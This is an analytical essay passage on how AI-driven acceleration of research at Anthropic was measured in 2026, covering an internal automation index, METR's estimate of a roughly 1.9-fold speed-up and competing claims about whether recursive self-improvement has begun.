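The first measure is the Anthropic R&D Automation Index. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how the company built it. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July 2026 and grouped them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of work, and a separate Claude model rated that work from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

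More than 90% of the work had reached at least AL3, where AI does large parts of a task under close direction, but none had reached AL5.

The index can jump even when automation changes little. Suppose AI leads a task once it does 90% of the steps. If its share of the steps rises from 88% to 91% in one of every four tasks, the index goes from zero to 25%, although AI's share of the total work rises by less than one percentage point. The rise from under 1% to 26% may therefore exaggerate how suddenly research changed. Whether AI "leads" a task is also a matter of judgment, like whether a government is "effective", and Anthropic's own model made that judgment.

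The other measures count how much AI a company uses, so they have the same weakness as the investment rate. OpenAI's spending per researcher rose steeply from late July, and Willison guesses that this was because staff gained access to a new model. If that model cost more to run, spending would rise faster than useful work. Anthropic found that its agents spent about 80% of their session time waiting for people to respond, so human attention was evidently still limiting the work months after agent hours passed human hours.

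Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, accused Anthropic of a "bait and switch" because it had shown faster coding under human direction, not a system improving itself. The two are different, but METR concluded in a May 2026 review of Anthropic's risk assessment that a large acceleration could come before full automation. Using AL5 to date the onset could therefore place it too late.

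### Has progress doubled?

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which requires progress to have stayed at about twice its earlier pace. In September 2026 the company judged that it had not reached this threshold. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times when it released Claude Opus 5.5 that month, and 1.7 times later that autumn in its documentation for Haiku 5.5.

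METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed on 5 November. METR staff spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data, including results for unreleased models, and interviewed about fifteen employees. They found that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5–2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

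That interval leaves out some of the uncertainty. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) gives METR's two possible explanations for the lower figure. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, in which case Anthropic's true acceleration is below 1.9, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

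According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the typical earlier rate was 25% higher than METR measured, the speed-up would be about 1.5 times.

METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not responsible, and thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. On these figures, progress without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before, and AI multiplied that pace by about 1.6, so AI alone would not have doubled the pace.

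Staff estimates suggest a much larger effect. In informal polls, employees with access to the most capable internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. A real doubling of research effort would satisfy Cunningham and colleagues' condition if the newer model scored less than 4.5 points higher. But METR considered the polls very weak evidence, partly because faster individuals do not make the whole company faster by the same factor.

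Whether Anthropic has now crossed its own threshold is disputed. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks it has, based on the assessment and the policy. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions and said the company would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stood against the policy.

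METR recognised the change about 13 months after October 2025, far sooner than economists using an eight-year growth rule could have. But one year of faster progress is much weaker evidence that the change will last than eight years would be. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (mid-2026), Todd still thought it was too early to tell, although he saw possible signs at Anthropic.

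People outside the company had less evidence. Mowshowitz notes that, from released models alone, one could argue that capability had jumped once with Mythos and otherwise grown at the old rate. The unreleased models made that argument much harder to defend. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Outsiders therefore cannot repeat the work behind METR's conclusion.

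### Three statements from September 2026

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei wrote that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". In a paper that month, 22 researchers stated that an intelligence explosion had not occurred. The writer Ramez Naam argued in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the rate of progress had not kept rising.

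Amodei and the 22 researchers could both be right. In a July note for METR, Cunningham and Parker Whitfill found that people use "recursive self-improvement" for anything from AI giving some help with its own development to fully autonomous progress. The table shows how five possible meanings apply to the evidence from late 2026.

| Possible meaning of "it has started" | Evidence in late 2026 |
|---|---|
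| AI contributes to its own improvement | yes, and it has for years |
| AI makes progress much faster | probably at Anthropic, less clear elsewhere |
| Progress would speed up without added people or computing power | probably not, on Cunningham and colleagues' main figures |
| AI builds its successor without people | no |
| Capabilities are heading towards infinity within a finite time | no evidence |

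Amodei's statement is true in the first sense and probably in the second. It does not fit his own company's definition, in which a model builds its successor fully autonomously, unless "starting" means only that AI is moving in that direction. Cunningham and colleagues reserve "intelligence explosion" for the last row, so one can accept everything in the first two rows and still deny that an intelligence explosion has occurred.

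Naam's claim that progress sped up once, but has not kept accelerating, is empirical. If an index rises by 8 points a year and then by 15, progress has sped up once. For it to keep accelerating, the yearly rise would have to keep growing, to 20 points and then 30. Epoch AI's figures for the whole industry support him. In September 2026, Epoch estimated that its index had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, with no clear further acceleration.

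METR's figure of 1.9 suggests the opposite, but it covers only one company, and it was published two months after Naam wrote and includes models he could not have known about. It also compares only two periods, so it cannot show whether progress is still accelerating. If Anthropic's progress now continues at twice the old pace, the company will make four years' worth of earlier progress in the next two years. If the pace doubles again after one year, it will make six years' worth. Index scores could distinguish these two cases by late 2028 if the benchmarks remain hard enough and Anthropic lets outsiders see the results.
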